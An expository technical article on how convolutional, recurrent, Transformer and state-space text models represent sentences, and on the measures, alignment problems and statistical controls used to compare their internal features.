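# Comparing the internal representations of convolutional, recurrent and other neural text models

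## How convolutional and recurrent networks represent text, and what counts as a similar feature

A neural text model turns a sentence into numbers and computes an answer from them, such as whether a film review is favourable. Each layer between the input and the answer produces a vector of activations for every word or for the whole sentence, and this vector is the layer's *representation* of that word or sentence. Each coordinate of the vector is a *unit*, or neuron. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes, either in one unit or in a direction across many. Convolutional networks (CNNs) and recurrent networks (RNNs) are two of the main designs. A CNN computes each unit from a fixed window of neighbouring words, while an RNN reads the words in order and carries a state from one to the next.

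Convolutional networks (CNNs) and recurrent networks (RNNs) often score about equally well on text tasks. Yin, Kann and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative Study of CNN and RNN for Natural Language Processing*, trained both from scratch on seven tasks and tuned each separately. On textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), their CNN scored 77.1% and their LSTM, a gated RNN, 77.9%. On matching questions to database relations, the CNN scored 71.5% and the LSTM 71.4%. The widest gap was in sentiment classification, where the CNN scored 82.4% and a GRU, another gated RNN, 86.3%. These scores don't show whether the networks use the same features.

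### One sentence through a CNN

Take the sentence "the film was not good". Each word enters as a vector, $\mathbf{x}_1$ to $\mathbf{x}_5$. In the one-layer network that Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, described, a *filter* is a set of weights $\mathbf{w}$ that spans $h$ consecutive words and gives one number per window:

$$c_i = f(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1} + b)$$

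Here $\mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1}$ is the window's word vectors laid end to end, $b$ is a constant, and $f$ is a nonlinearity (in Kim's experiments, one that replaces negative sums with zero). With $h = 3$ the sentence has three windows: "the film was", "film was not" and "was not good". Suppose training has produced a filter that responds to a negation followed by praise. Its three outputs might be 0, 0.1 and 0.9. Max-pooling then keeps the largest:

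$$\hat{c} = \max(c_1, \ldots, c_{n-h+1}) = 0.9$$

Pooling discards both position and count, so the result would be the same if "was not good" opened a forty-word review or occurred twice. Kim used 100 filters of each width (3, 4 and 5 words), so a sentence of any length becomes a vector of 300 maxima, which the last layer uses to compute the label. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) treats a filter as a learned detector of informative k-grams, or runs of k words.

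A single width-3 unit cannot relate two words more than two places apart. Stacking layers widens the *receptive field*, the stretch of input that can affect a unit. Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* that four layers of width 3 span nine tokens.

### The same sentence through an LSTM

An LSTM takes the words one at a time. At step $t$ it combines the current word $\mathbf{x}_t$ with the previous state $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$. Write $\mathbf{v}_t$ for these two vectors laid end to end. The equations of Yin and colleagues then come down to four lines:

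$$\mathbf{i}_t = \sigma(\mathbf{A}_i \mathbf{v}_t + \mathbf{a}_i)$$

$$\mathbf{g}_t = \tanh(\mathbf{A}_g \mathbf{v}_t + \mathbf{a}_g)$$

$$\mathbf{m}_t = \mathbf{i}_t * \mathbf{g}_t + \mathbf{f}_t * \mathbf{m}_{t-1}$$

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{o}_t * \tanh(\mathbf{m}_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each coordinate to the range from 0 to 1, so $\mathbf{i}_t$ works as a gate. The forget gate $\mathbf{f}_t$ and the output gate $\mathbf{o}_t$ have the same form but their own weights. Training sets the weights $\mathbf{A}$ and the constants $\mathbf{a}$. The vector $\mathbf{g}_t$ is candidate content, $\mathbf{m}_t$ is a running memory, and the asterisk denotes coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication.

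At "not", the fourth word, an open input gate can write a large value into one coordinate of the memory. If the forget gate stays near 1 at the fifth step, the value survives. The state $\mathbf{h}_4$ also enters every gate at that step, so "good" changes the memory differently after "not" than it would after "very". The equations don't limit how far back "not" can be, but training has to find weights that preserve the information. A GRU works similarly, with two gates and no separate memory. The name LSTM covers several variants. In the one that *LSTM* (2015) describes, the gates also take the memory as direct input, through extra "peephole" weights.

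Yin and colleagues used the last state, here $\mathbf{h}_5$, as the sentence vector, but the states can also be pooled across the sentence. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) ran one LSTM forwards and another backwards (a BiLSTM), joined the two states at each word, and took either the maximum or the mean of each coordinate over the sentence. On textual entailment, the max-pooled version scored 84.5% and the mean-pooled version 78.2%, while a four-layer convolutional network with max-pooling at each layer scored 83.4%. Changing the pooling within the BiLSTM changed accuracy by about six points, compared with about one point for switching from the max-pooled BiLSTM to the convolutional network. A difference between a max-pooled CNN and a last-state LSTM may therefore come from the pooling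 as well as the architecture.

### Gated CNNs, Transformers and state-space models

Some of the evidence concerns *gated CNNs*, which multiply the output of one convolution by a gate, between 0 and 1, that a second convolution computes. *A Fully Differentiable Beam Search Decoder* (2019) writes the layer as $(\mathbf{X} * \mathbf{W} + \mathbf{b}) \otimes \sigma(\mathbf{X} * \mathbf{W}' + \mathbf{b}')$, where $*$ now stands for convolution and $\otimes$ for multiplication unit by unit. In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016), gating lowered perplexity at predicting the next word (lower is better) from 115, for a stack of purely linear convolutions, to about 40.

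At each layer, a *Transformer* computes a position's new vector as a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. One layer can therefore connect "not" and "good" at any distance within its input, without using a window or a running state.

A *state-space model* is a recent kind of recurrent network. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives the update for Mamba, the best-known example, as $h_i = F_a(c_i) \circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$. Given the input $c_i$, the new state is linear in the old one, unlike in an LSTM, where the old state also passes through the gates. Mamba computes $c_i$ by a short convolution over the latest few tokens, so it combines convolution with recurrence. A finding about Transformers and Mamba is therefore poor evidence about CNNs and LSTMs without an argument that it transfers.

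### The activation matrix and four senses of "similar"

Most comparisons start from an *activation matrix* $\mathbf{X}$, which holds the activations of $N$ units at some layer of a network (the columns) for $M$ inputs (the rows). Running a second network on the same inputs gives $\mathbf{Y}$, which also has $M$ rows but may have a different number of columns. For text, a row can stand for a whole sentence or for one word position, and that choice affects the outcome, as does the choice of layer. Each row refers to the same input in both matrices, but the columns have no such correspondence, since nothing ties the seventeenth unit of a CNN to the seventeenth unit of an LSTM.

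*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025), a study mainly of image models, sorts similarity measures by how freely one matrix may be mapped onto the other. This gives three senses of "similar", and there is a fourth that is not based on the matrices.

*Shared information* is the most permissive criterion. It requires only that a simple function can recover from $\mathbf{Y}$ whatever a simple function can recover from $\mathbf{X}$. Kapoor and colleagues test it with an unrestricted linear map. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on frozen activations, tests it for one chosen property at a time.

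*Shared geometry* requires that inputs close together in one network are also close together in the other. One can check this by aligning the two networks' representation matrices using only rotations and reflections, or by comparing each network's table of similarities between inputs.

*Matching units or features* requires a particular unit or direction in one network to have activations that rise and fall with those of a counterpart in the other.

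*Shared computation* requires that the two networks produce their outputs by the same steps.

To see how they differ, suppose three networks have two units each, and the only properties that matter are whether a sentence contains a negation and whether it contains a word of praise.

| Sentence | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| the film was good | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.7, 0.7) |
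| the film was not good | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (1.4, 0) |
| the film was long | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| the film was not long | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (0.7, −0.7) |

A linear probe recovers both properties from all three networks, so they share information. In A, "the film was good" is equally far from "the film was not good" and "the film was long". In B, it is three times as far from the negated sentence as from the other, because B gives negation more weight. A and B therefore differ in geometry, even though their units match perfectly. Network C is A rotated by 45 degrees, which leaves every distance unchanged. But each unit of C mixes negation with praise, and none correlates with a unit of A above about 0.7 in absolute value. Two networks can therefore match in geometry but not in units, or the reverse, so the senses of similarity can't simply be ranked from weakest to strongest.

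In real networks too, representations with the same geometry can differ in how well their individual units match. Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of one of two image CNNs that differed only in random initialisation. The rotation preserves the geometry, but for VGG16 trained on ImageNet photographs, it lowered the highest unit-matching score across layers from 0.746 to 0.599. The individual units had therefore agreed beyond what the geometry explains. Vision Transformers showed no comparable effect, so units may not be the right things to match in every design.

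Two units can match on a set of sentences and still compute different things. The CNN filter that responds to "was not good" and a hypothetical LSTM unit that rises when praise follows a negation held in memory would both pick out only the second of the four sentences in the table. On "the film was not, to my mind, good", the width-3 filter stays low because none of its windows contains both "not" and "good", but the LSTM unit can still rise. A matrix built from short sentences would not reveal this difference. Similar behaviour is even weaker evidence of similar computation. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compared Transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on a numerical comparison task. The models behaved alike on the task, but within the Qwen family a few localised attention heads wrote the signal it needs, while in other families the signal appeared much earlier and across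 many components.

### Reasons to expect shared features, and reasons not to

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the expectation of shared features its usual name, *universality*, and stated it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They presented the claim as deliberate speculation and called their evidence anecdotal. It consisted mostly of two low-level features, detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, which recurred in four convolutional image networks. They also recognized that correlation does not show that two features are the same, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would correlate strongly and still be different features.

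Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a broader claim, that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They suggest three causes. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one; larger models are more likely to come near the best representation, if there is one; and deep networks favour simple solutions. For one idealised case they also give a derivation. Consider a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur near each other from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions its optimum satisfies

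$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

where $P(x_a \mid x_b)$ is the probability of $x_a$ occurring near $x_b$ and $c$ is a constant. The right-hand side depends on the data and not on the architecture, so a convolutional and a recurrent learner that both reached the optimum would share it. But the equation fixes only inner products between inputs. That is shared geometry, and any rotation of the units satisfies it equally well.

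It is doubtful how far this argument applies to the older text models. Huh and colleagues restrict it to systems that perform well on many tasks, and they allow that special-purpose systems may find shortcuts. A small sentiment classifier is highly special-purpose. Their evidence is also mixed. Among 78 image models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations, but the agreement between language and image models reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is high.

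Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with layer width and the number of layer pairs searched, even for unrelated representations. They estimated the chance level by shuffling the rows of one matrix so that inputs no longer corresponded. After they corrected for it, the convergence in global measures largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that covariation cannot determine what a representation is about, a general form of the difficulty with fur and dogs.

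The contrary expectation is that architecture acts as a *prior*, biasing a network towards some solutions over others. Conneau, Schwenk and colleagues argued for convolution this way in 2016. They noted that a network with one hidden layer can in principle learn any real-valued function, but that a structure suited to the problem constrains the search and makes good solutions easier to find. Characters combine into words and words into phrases, and a stack of convolutions has the same hierarchy, whereas they called LSTMs "generic learning machines" without task-specific structure. On this view, even where CNNs and RNNs can compute the same functions, training should lead them to different features, with CNNs representing local phrases and RNNs representing properties of the whole sequence.

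Some of Yin and colleagues' results fit that picture. Their GRU correctly judged that a review ending "you wo n't want to miss" was favourable. The CNN got it wrong, presumably because of the negative-sounding fragments. The CNN did better on a long sentence with one telling word, "loosens". The two scored about the same on sentences under ten words, and the GRU's advantage grew with length. But these are differences in behaviour, illustrated by four sentences, and the GRU's reliance on its last state may explain part of them.

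*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) complicates both expectations. It reports a similarity of 0.864 between randomly initialised Transformer language models and only 0.612 between trained ones, measured by centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. Much of the similarity between models of the same design may therefore exist before training. Because a CNN and an LSTM lack that common starting point, they could well be less similar than two Transformers, and any similarity between them would be harder to attribute to shared architecture.

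If two models have similar features, an explanation found in one may carry over to the other. Wang and colleagues define universality as this transfer of findings between models. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, but if it mostly failed, they would have to study a few important models one at a time. For text networks, what carries over depends on the kind of similarity. Suppose a probe for negation works on an LSTM. If a CNN encodes the same information, a researcher can expect a newly trained probe to work on it too. Expecting the CNN to have a negation unit because the LSTM has one requires evidence that the units match. Predicting what the CNN will do when someone switches that unit off requires evidence that the two models share the computation.

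## What must be matched before two networks can be compared

Aligning the rows of a CNN's activation matrix with those of an LSTM's takes some work, because the two architectures associate activations with words differently. Their layers also have no predefined correspondence, and two networks usually differ in more than architecture.

### Positions and tokens

At word 7 of a sentence, the state of a left-to-right LSTM depends on words 1 to 7. A width-3 convolutional unit at the same position depends on words 7 to 9 in Kim's numbering, or words 6 to 8 if the window is centred. The coordinates of a max-pooled vector may come from different parts of the sentence.

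Pairing activations by index can therefore go wrong even in a short sentence. In "the film was not good", the third filter output comes from "was not good" and the third LSTM state from "the film was", which share only the word "was". Pairing each window with the state at its last word, here $c_3$ with $\mathbf{h}_5$, is better because the LSTM has then processed every word in the window. But it has also processed "the film", and in a long review the state may carry a great deal of information from outside the window.

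Recurrent states also change considerably along a text. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained LSTMs to predict the next word on two text collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. They sorted the states into 20 groups by position (tokens 0, 20, 40 and so on in the first, tokens 1, 21, 41 and so on in the second) and compared each group with the last using canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the most correlated directions in two sets of activations, so it disregards any invertible linear change of axes. If each step had only rotated the state, all the groups would have scored as alike, as they did for a toy recurrent network built to work that way. The LSTM groups had little similarity to the last one until late in the sequence.

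The rows of two such groups stand for different words, so the new words alone could explain some of the change. To check this, Morcos and colleagues fed the LSTMs the same input 20 times in a row. Under CCA, the states at successive steps were highly similar when the repetition began early in the text, but much less similar when it began after many different words. How the state changes therefore depends on earlier words as well as the current one. This result compares positions within one network, so it gives no direct evidence about CNNs. Its main relevance to comparing the two designs is that rows need to be aligned, since even two copies of the same LSTM's states may look dissimilar if their rows are offset by several positions.

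An offset of one token position can also affect the comparison. Wang and colleagues traced how Mamba completes a repeated pair, predicting "B" when given "A B" and later "A" again. They replaced activations one place at a time and observed how the prediction changed. The information about B entered Mamba's running state at the token after B, where the short convolution combines A and B. The Transformer showed no such delay. Comparing the two networks position by position would therefore miss, at B, information that appears in Mamba's state one token later.

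One remedy is to search for the best offset. *Modeling the dynamics of human brain activity with recurrent neural networks* (2016) did this for a network that predicts brain responses. It correlated each hidden unit with features of the stimulus at a range of delays and assigned the unit the delay with the highest correlation. However, a search over offsets will also turn up chance matches. Another remedy is to make each row a whole sentence and pool both networks in the same way, which removes the alignment problem but discards whatever the networks encode about individual words. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a study of Transformers, instead made every token position a row.

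Word-level rows are also harder to match if the networks split text differently. If one network treats "unwatchable" as a single word and the other splits it into "un", "watch" and "able", the second has three rows where the first has one. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, kept only the vector of the last sub-word. This suits a left-to-right RNN, which has processed the whole word only by that point. It suits a CNN less well, because a width-3 window centred on "able" leaves out "un" and extends into the following word, while the window centred on "watch" covers the word exactly. Sub-words also mean that a CNN's window covers fewer words, since three tokens may make up only one. The cleanest solution is to give both networks the same tokeniser, as the Transformer and Mamba models in Wang and colleagues' study had, but this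 is possible only if one can train the models or choose them freely.

### Layers and widths

A two-layer LSTM and a sixteen-layer CNN have no obvious layer-to-layer correspondence. Researchers usually compute a similarity score for each of the 32 pairs of layers and arrange the scores in a grid. If the highest scores run along the diagonal, layers match by relative depth, so layer $l$ of $L$ in one network corresponds to layer $lL'/L$ of $L'$ in the other.

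Several grids show this pattern. Wu and colleagues found it between the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, a Transformer. Wang and colleagues found that a feature in layer $l$ of their 12-layer Transformer most often had its counterpart near layer $2l$ of the 24-layer Mamba. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) compared image CNNs of different depths in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* and found that the extra layers of the deeper network fell between those of the shallower one. One exception is XLNet, a Transformer with an unusual training objective, whose lower layers resembled the higher layers of BERT.

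None of these pairs compares a CNN with an LSTM, and the rule probably would not carry over to that case. It would pair the first LSTM layer with the eighth convolutional layer and the second with the sixteenth. With width-3 filters, the eighth layer spans 17 words and the sixteenth 33, whereas the first LSTM layer can already draw on the whole preceding text. Matching by relative depth would therefore give different pairs from matching by receptive field, at least for long inputs, so it seems safer to publish results for every pair of layers than to fix the pairs in advance.

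A grid of layer similarities is informative only if the similarity measure can identify corresponding layers when the correct match is known. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image CNN from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the corresponding one. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) succeeded 99.3% of the time, while no CCA-based measure succeeded more than 15.1% of the time. With Transformers, however, every measure they tried did reasonably well. How well a measure works on one architecture is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on another, so a study of CNNs and LSTMs should run the check on both.

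Picking out the best cell of the grid brings in the bias that Gröger and colleagues identified, since the largest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. They bound the effect as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\max}] \le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

Here $T_{\max}$ is the best score, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the average and spread of the chance scores, $M$ is the number of layer pairs and $C$ is a constant. In simulations with unrelated random layers, the best CKA score was higher for pairs of 128-layer networks than for pairs of two-layer ones. A deep CNN's extra layers therefore give it an advantage over a shallow CNN when the best scores of the two against an LSTM are compared.

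Width has a similar effect. For CKA, Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level grows roughly as $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of units and $n$ the number of rows. In their idealised case, where both networks have $d$ uncorrelated units of equal variance, it is about $d/(n+d)$. Two unrelated 300-unit layers would then score about 0.23 on 1,000 sentences but only 0.003 on 100,000 independent rows. Scores based on nearest neighbours are less affected by width, because their chance level is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours, however many units the layers have. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a measure is unchanged by any invertible linear map, it gives all full-rank representations the same score once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, which makes it useless for comparing them.

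### Why the axes are arbitrary

Hidden units have no inherent order (*Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks*, 2024). Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function the network computes unchanged. The nonlinearity determines whether the axes can also be rotated without changing that function.

Consider a layer that computes $\sigma(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$ and passes the result to weights $\mathbf{V}$. Suppose there are invertible matrices $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$ such that, for every $\mathbf{z}$,

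$$\sigma(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{B}\,\sigma(\mathbf{z})$$

One can then replace $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{V}$ with $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{V}\mathbf{B}^{-1}$, which changes the activations but not the output. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which matrices $\mathbf{A}$ qualify. Without a nonlinearity, any invertible matrix qualifies, including rotations. With a sigmoid, only matrices that reorder the units qualify. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, $\mathbf{A}$ may reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number.

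The point $(1, -1)$ shows why ReLU rules out rotation. ReLU maps it to $(1, 0)$. If a 45-degree rotation first turns the point into $(0, -1.41)$, ReLU gives $(0, 0)$, and no invertible matrix maps $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested the idea on a small image CNN. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze everything up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network recovered much better from a random reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation.

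In text models, the word vectors are a place where rotation is harmless. Both a CNN and an LSTM multiply them by weights before any nonlinearity, so one can rotate every word vector and let the first layer's weights undo it. Kim's filters use ReLU, which fixes their axes up to order and positive scale. An LSTM's gates multiply coordinate by coordinate, which generally rules out rotating the memory, but the equations leave another freedom. Because tanh is an odd function, one can reverse the sign of a coordinate of $\mathbf{g}_t$, $\mathbf{m}_t$ and $\mathbf{h}_t$, reverse the weights that read it, and leave the output unchanged. A CNN unit and an LSTM unit that carry the same feature could therefore have a strong negative correlation. (Max-pooling over the LSTM's states removes this freedom, since the maximum treats high and low values differently.)

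These restrictions apply to rewriting a single network. They don't guarantee that two separately trained networks will settle on the same axes, and a difference in axes has a large effect on any unit-by-unit comparison. Let $a$ and $b$ be two uncorrelated units with equal variance $s^2$. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variance of $u$ is again $s^2$, and its covariance with $a$ is $s^2/\sqrt{2}$, so

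$$\mathrm{corr}(u, a) = \frac{s^2/\sqrt{2}}{s \cdot s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

The same holds for $u$ with $b$ and, apart from sign, for $v$ with either. Now take two inputs that differ by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$. Their squared distance after the rotation is

$$\frac{(\Delta a + \Delta b)^2}{2} + \frac{(\Delta b - \Delta a)^2}{2} = \Delta a^2 + \Delta b^2$$

which is what it was before. This is how networks A and C were related in the earlier table of film sentences. More mixing lowers the correlations further. A unit that combines $k$ such units equally correlates with each at only $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.1 for a hundred units, although a linear probe could still recover everything.

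Researchers disagree about which changes of axes a measure should ignore. Morcos and colleagues favour ignoring every invertible linear map, because a layer's output typically passes through such a map before its next use. Kornblith and colleagues reply that these maps can affect training even if they do not affect the finished function. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the input varies most, and these directions are consistent across networks trained from different starting points. Kornblith and colleagues would therefore ignore only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

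In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) say that which transformations to disregard depends on the context. For comparing shared information, it makes sense to disregard all linear maps. For shared geometry, Kornblith and colleagues' choice is the natural one. For matching units, a comparison should allow little beyond reordering, rescaling and changes of sign.

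### Differences other than architecture

Wu and colleagues compared published models and found that the training objective considerably affected how similar their representations were. ELMo is a recurrent model trained to predict words from both directions, and one variant keeps that objective but uses a Transformer. The variant resembled the recurrent ELMo models and GPT more than it resembled BERT and XLNet, which are Transformers with other objectives. Training data may also have contributed, because models within a family, unlike those from different families, had usually learned from the same text. Wu and colleagues acknowledged this and said it was difficult to control for, given the cost of training such models. In image CNNs, where retraining is cheaper, Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different datasets were similar in their early layers but not in their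 later ones.

Small CNNs and LSTMs can use the same data, objective and tokeniser, but their sizes are harder to match. An LSTM with 300 inputs and 300 units has four weight matrices of 300 × 600, or 720,000 weights. A convolutional filter spanning three tokens of the same inputs has 900 weights, so a convolutional layer would need 800 filters to have as many weights as the LSTM. Its layer would then be more than twice as wide as the LSTM's, and width affects the scores, but giving both layers the same width leaves the LSTM with far more weights.

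Differences in task performance can also confound a comparison. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), models trained on one task had a CKA near zero with models trained on others because training on that task had failed. Morcos and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between test accuracy and CCA distance among image CNNs of varying width, so the more accurate networks were also more alike. Width and accuracy rose together in that experiment, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the similarity.

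### Controls that make a score readable

A similarity of 0.7 between a CNN and an LSTM cannot be interpreted without a reference value. The most useful reference is a *seed baseline*, the similarity between networks of the same design that differ only in random initialisation. Without it, researchers may mistake differences that any retraining would produce for effects of the architecture.

Wang and colleagues compared Mamba with a Transformer using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The best match for a Transformer feature in Mamba had an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Transformers with different seeds and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same Transformer. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 therefore came from the method and from ordinary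 variation between training runs. The change of architecture added only 0.02 on average.

Comparing a CNN with an LSTM requires a baseline for each design. Suppose CNNs agree with each other at 0.9 and LSTMs at 0.6. A score of 0.6 between the designs would look poor against the CNN baseline, but it would equal the agreement between two LSTMs. A single pair of seeds also gives a weak baseline. *Unraveling Syntax* used 30 seeds, which gave 435 pairs.

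Untrained networks show how much similarity exists before any learning. An untrained CNN and an untrained LSTM that receive the same word vectors may arrange sentences alike just because sentences with similar words have similar inputs. Wu and colleagues found that the lowest layers of trained models resembled many layers of randomly initialised ones, possibly because random layers mostly pass the input along. They also found that random models were more alike within a family than across families. The control can also support a finding. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in Transformers, LSTMs, GRUs and simple RNNs. Randomly initialised networks did not produce it under the same linear probe, so high-dimensional activations alone could not account for the result.

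*Shuffling the rows* of one matrix, as Gröger and colleagues do, gives the chance level for that particular width, sample size and measure. They repeat the shuffle many times (200 in their simulations) and take a threshold $\tau$ that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, they then rescale the observed score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

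With a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.20 after correction. If a study reports the highest score in a grid of layer comparisons, it must apply each shuffle to all layers at once and take the highest score from each shuffled grid. Correcting each cell separately still leaves the maximum too high.

When each row represents a word, rows from the same sentence are not independent. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data require restricted shuffles that preserve the dependence within each group. For text, one could swap whole sentences of equal length.

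Another control is to shuffle the words within each sentence before either network processes it. If the score between the CNN and the LSTM barely falls, their similarity probably depends mostly on which words occur and little on word order. Shuffling rows cannot be used to test this, because it destroys agreement from both sources.

*Matching in skill* ensures that a low similarity score does not reflect one network's failure to learn. The match should be on held-out data, because networks with similar training loss can differ in what they have learned. Morcos and colleagues trained some image CNNs on correct labels and others on randomised labels, and all reached near-zero training loss. In the later hidden layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more like one another than those that had memorised random labels were. For text, it would also help to match accuracy separately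 on short and long sentences, since the advantage of Yin and colleagues' GRU over their CNN grew with sentence length.

Networks that perform equally well can still learn different representations. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 image CNNs of identical structure with various learning rates. All reached similar training loss, and many reached similar test accuracy, but their representations fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate. Researchers who train a CNN at one learning rate and an LSTM at another could therefore mistake an effect of learning rate for an effect of architecture, unless they also vary the learning rate within each architecture.

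## Evidence from theory: what both designs can compute

Without training a CNN or an RNN, researchers can work out which functions each can compute. Some simplified versions of the two designs can compute exactly the same functions. Any difference in what those versions learn must therefore come from training, not from a limit on what they can compute.

### A recurrence as a filter over the whole past

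Take a recurrent network with one unit, one number $x(t)$ per word and no nonlinearity:

$$h(t) = 0.5\,h(t-1) + x(t)$$

Substituting the same equation for $h(t-1)$, then for $h(t-2)$ and so on, gives

$$h(t) = x(t) + 0.5\,x(t-1) + 0.25\,x(t-2) + 0.125\,x(t-3) + \ldots$$

This is a convolution. Its filter applies the same weights, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, at every position and reaches back to the first word. In a long text the weights sum to almost 2, and the three most recent words account for 1.75, or 87.5%, so a width-3 CNN could imitate this unit fairly closely. In general, if the recurrence multiplies its state by $a$ at each step, a window of $k$ words covers a share $1 - a^k$ of the weight. With $a = 0.9$, three words cover only 27%, and reaching 87.5% takes 20 words.

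The same substitution works when the state is a vector and matrices replace the single numbers:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}_t, \qquad \mathbf{y}_t = \mathbf{C}\mathbf{h}_t$$

$$\mathbf{y}_t = \mathbf{C}\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{C}\mathbf{A}\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \mathbf{C}\mathbf{A}^2\mathbf{B}\,\mathbf{x}_{t-2} + \ldots$$

Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2021) built a layer on this identity in *Combining Recurrent, Convolutional, and Continuous-time Models with Linear State-Space Layers*. The layer can run as a convolution during training, when the whole sequence is available, and as a recurrence when inputs arrive one at a time. State-space models of this type are *linear time-invariant*, which means $\mathbf{A}$, $\mathbf{B}$ and $\mathbf{C}$ stay the same at every step.

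The equivalence also holds in the other direction. Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs*, restate a standard result that a linear RNN with enough units can reproduce any linear convolution over sequences of a given length. For a width-3 filter with weights $\mathbf{w}_1$, $\mathbf{w}_2$ and $\mathbf{w}_3$, three units are enough:

$$p_t = \mathbf{w}_1 \cdot \mathbf{x}_t, \qquad q_t = p_{t-1} + \mathbf{w}_2 \cdot \mathbf{x}_t, \qquad y_t = q_{t-1} + \mathbf{w}_3 \cdot \mathbf{x}_t$$

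The unit $y_t$ equals the filter's output for the window that ends at word $t$, while $p_t$ and $q_t$ hold partial sums for incomplete windows. Another linear RNN could store the last three word vectors and apply the filter to them. With 300-dimensional word vectors, its state would have 900 coordinates instead of three, but its output would be the same.

Two networks can compute exactly the same function with very different internal representations. In this example, the CNN has one unit, one RNN has three, and the other RNN has 900. A linear probe could recover the identity of the previous word from the 900 units, but generally not from the three.

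### Why input-dependent gates break the equivalence

A gated RNN has no fixed filter. Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Recurrences*, unrolled a simplified gated unit, $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + u_t$, in which the forget gate $f_t$ and the new content $u_t$ depend only on the current word. The result is

$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} u_j \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k$$

where the product equals 1 for the latest word. Each earlier word has a weight equal to the product of all later forget gates, and those gates depend on which words came later.

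Suppose the gate is 0.1 at "but" and 0.9 at every other word. At the end of "dull at first but moving", the weight on "dull" is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \approx 0.07$. If "and" replaces "but", the weight rises to $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. A fixed filter would give the word four places back the same weight in both phrases. An LSTM's gates also depend on the previous state, so its weights vary with earlier words too.

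Mamba has input-dependent parameters of this kind. Gu and Dao (2023) proved in *Mamba* that the simplest case of its update is a gated recurrence, $h_t = (1 - g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, where the gate $g_t$ is computed from the current input. According to *TIDES* (2026), the later versions Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 are not time-invariant either.

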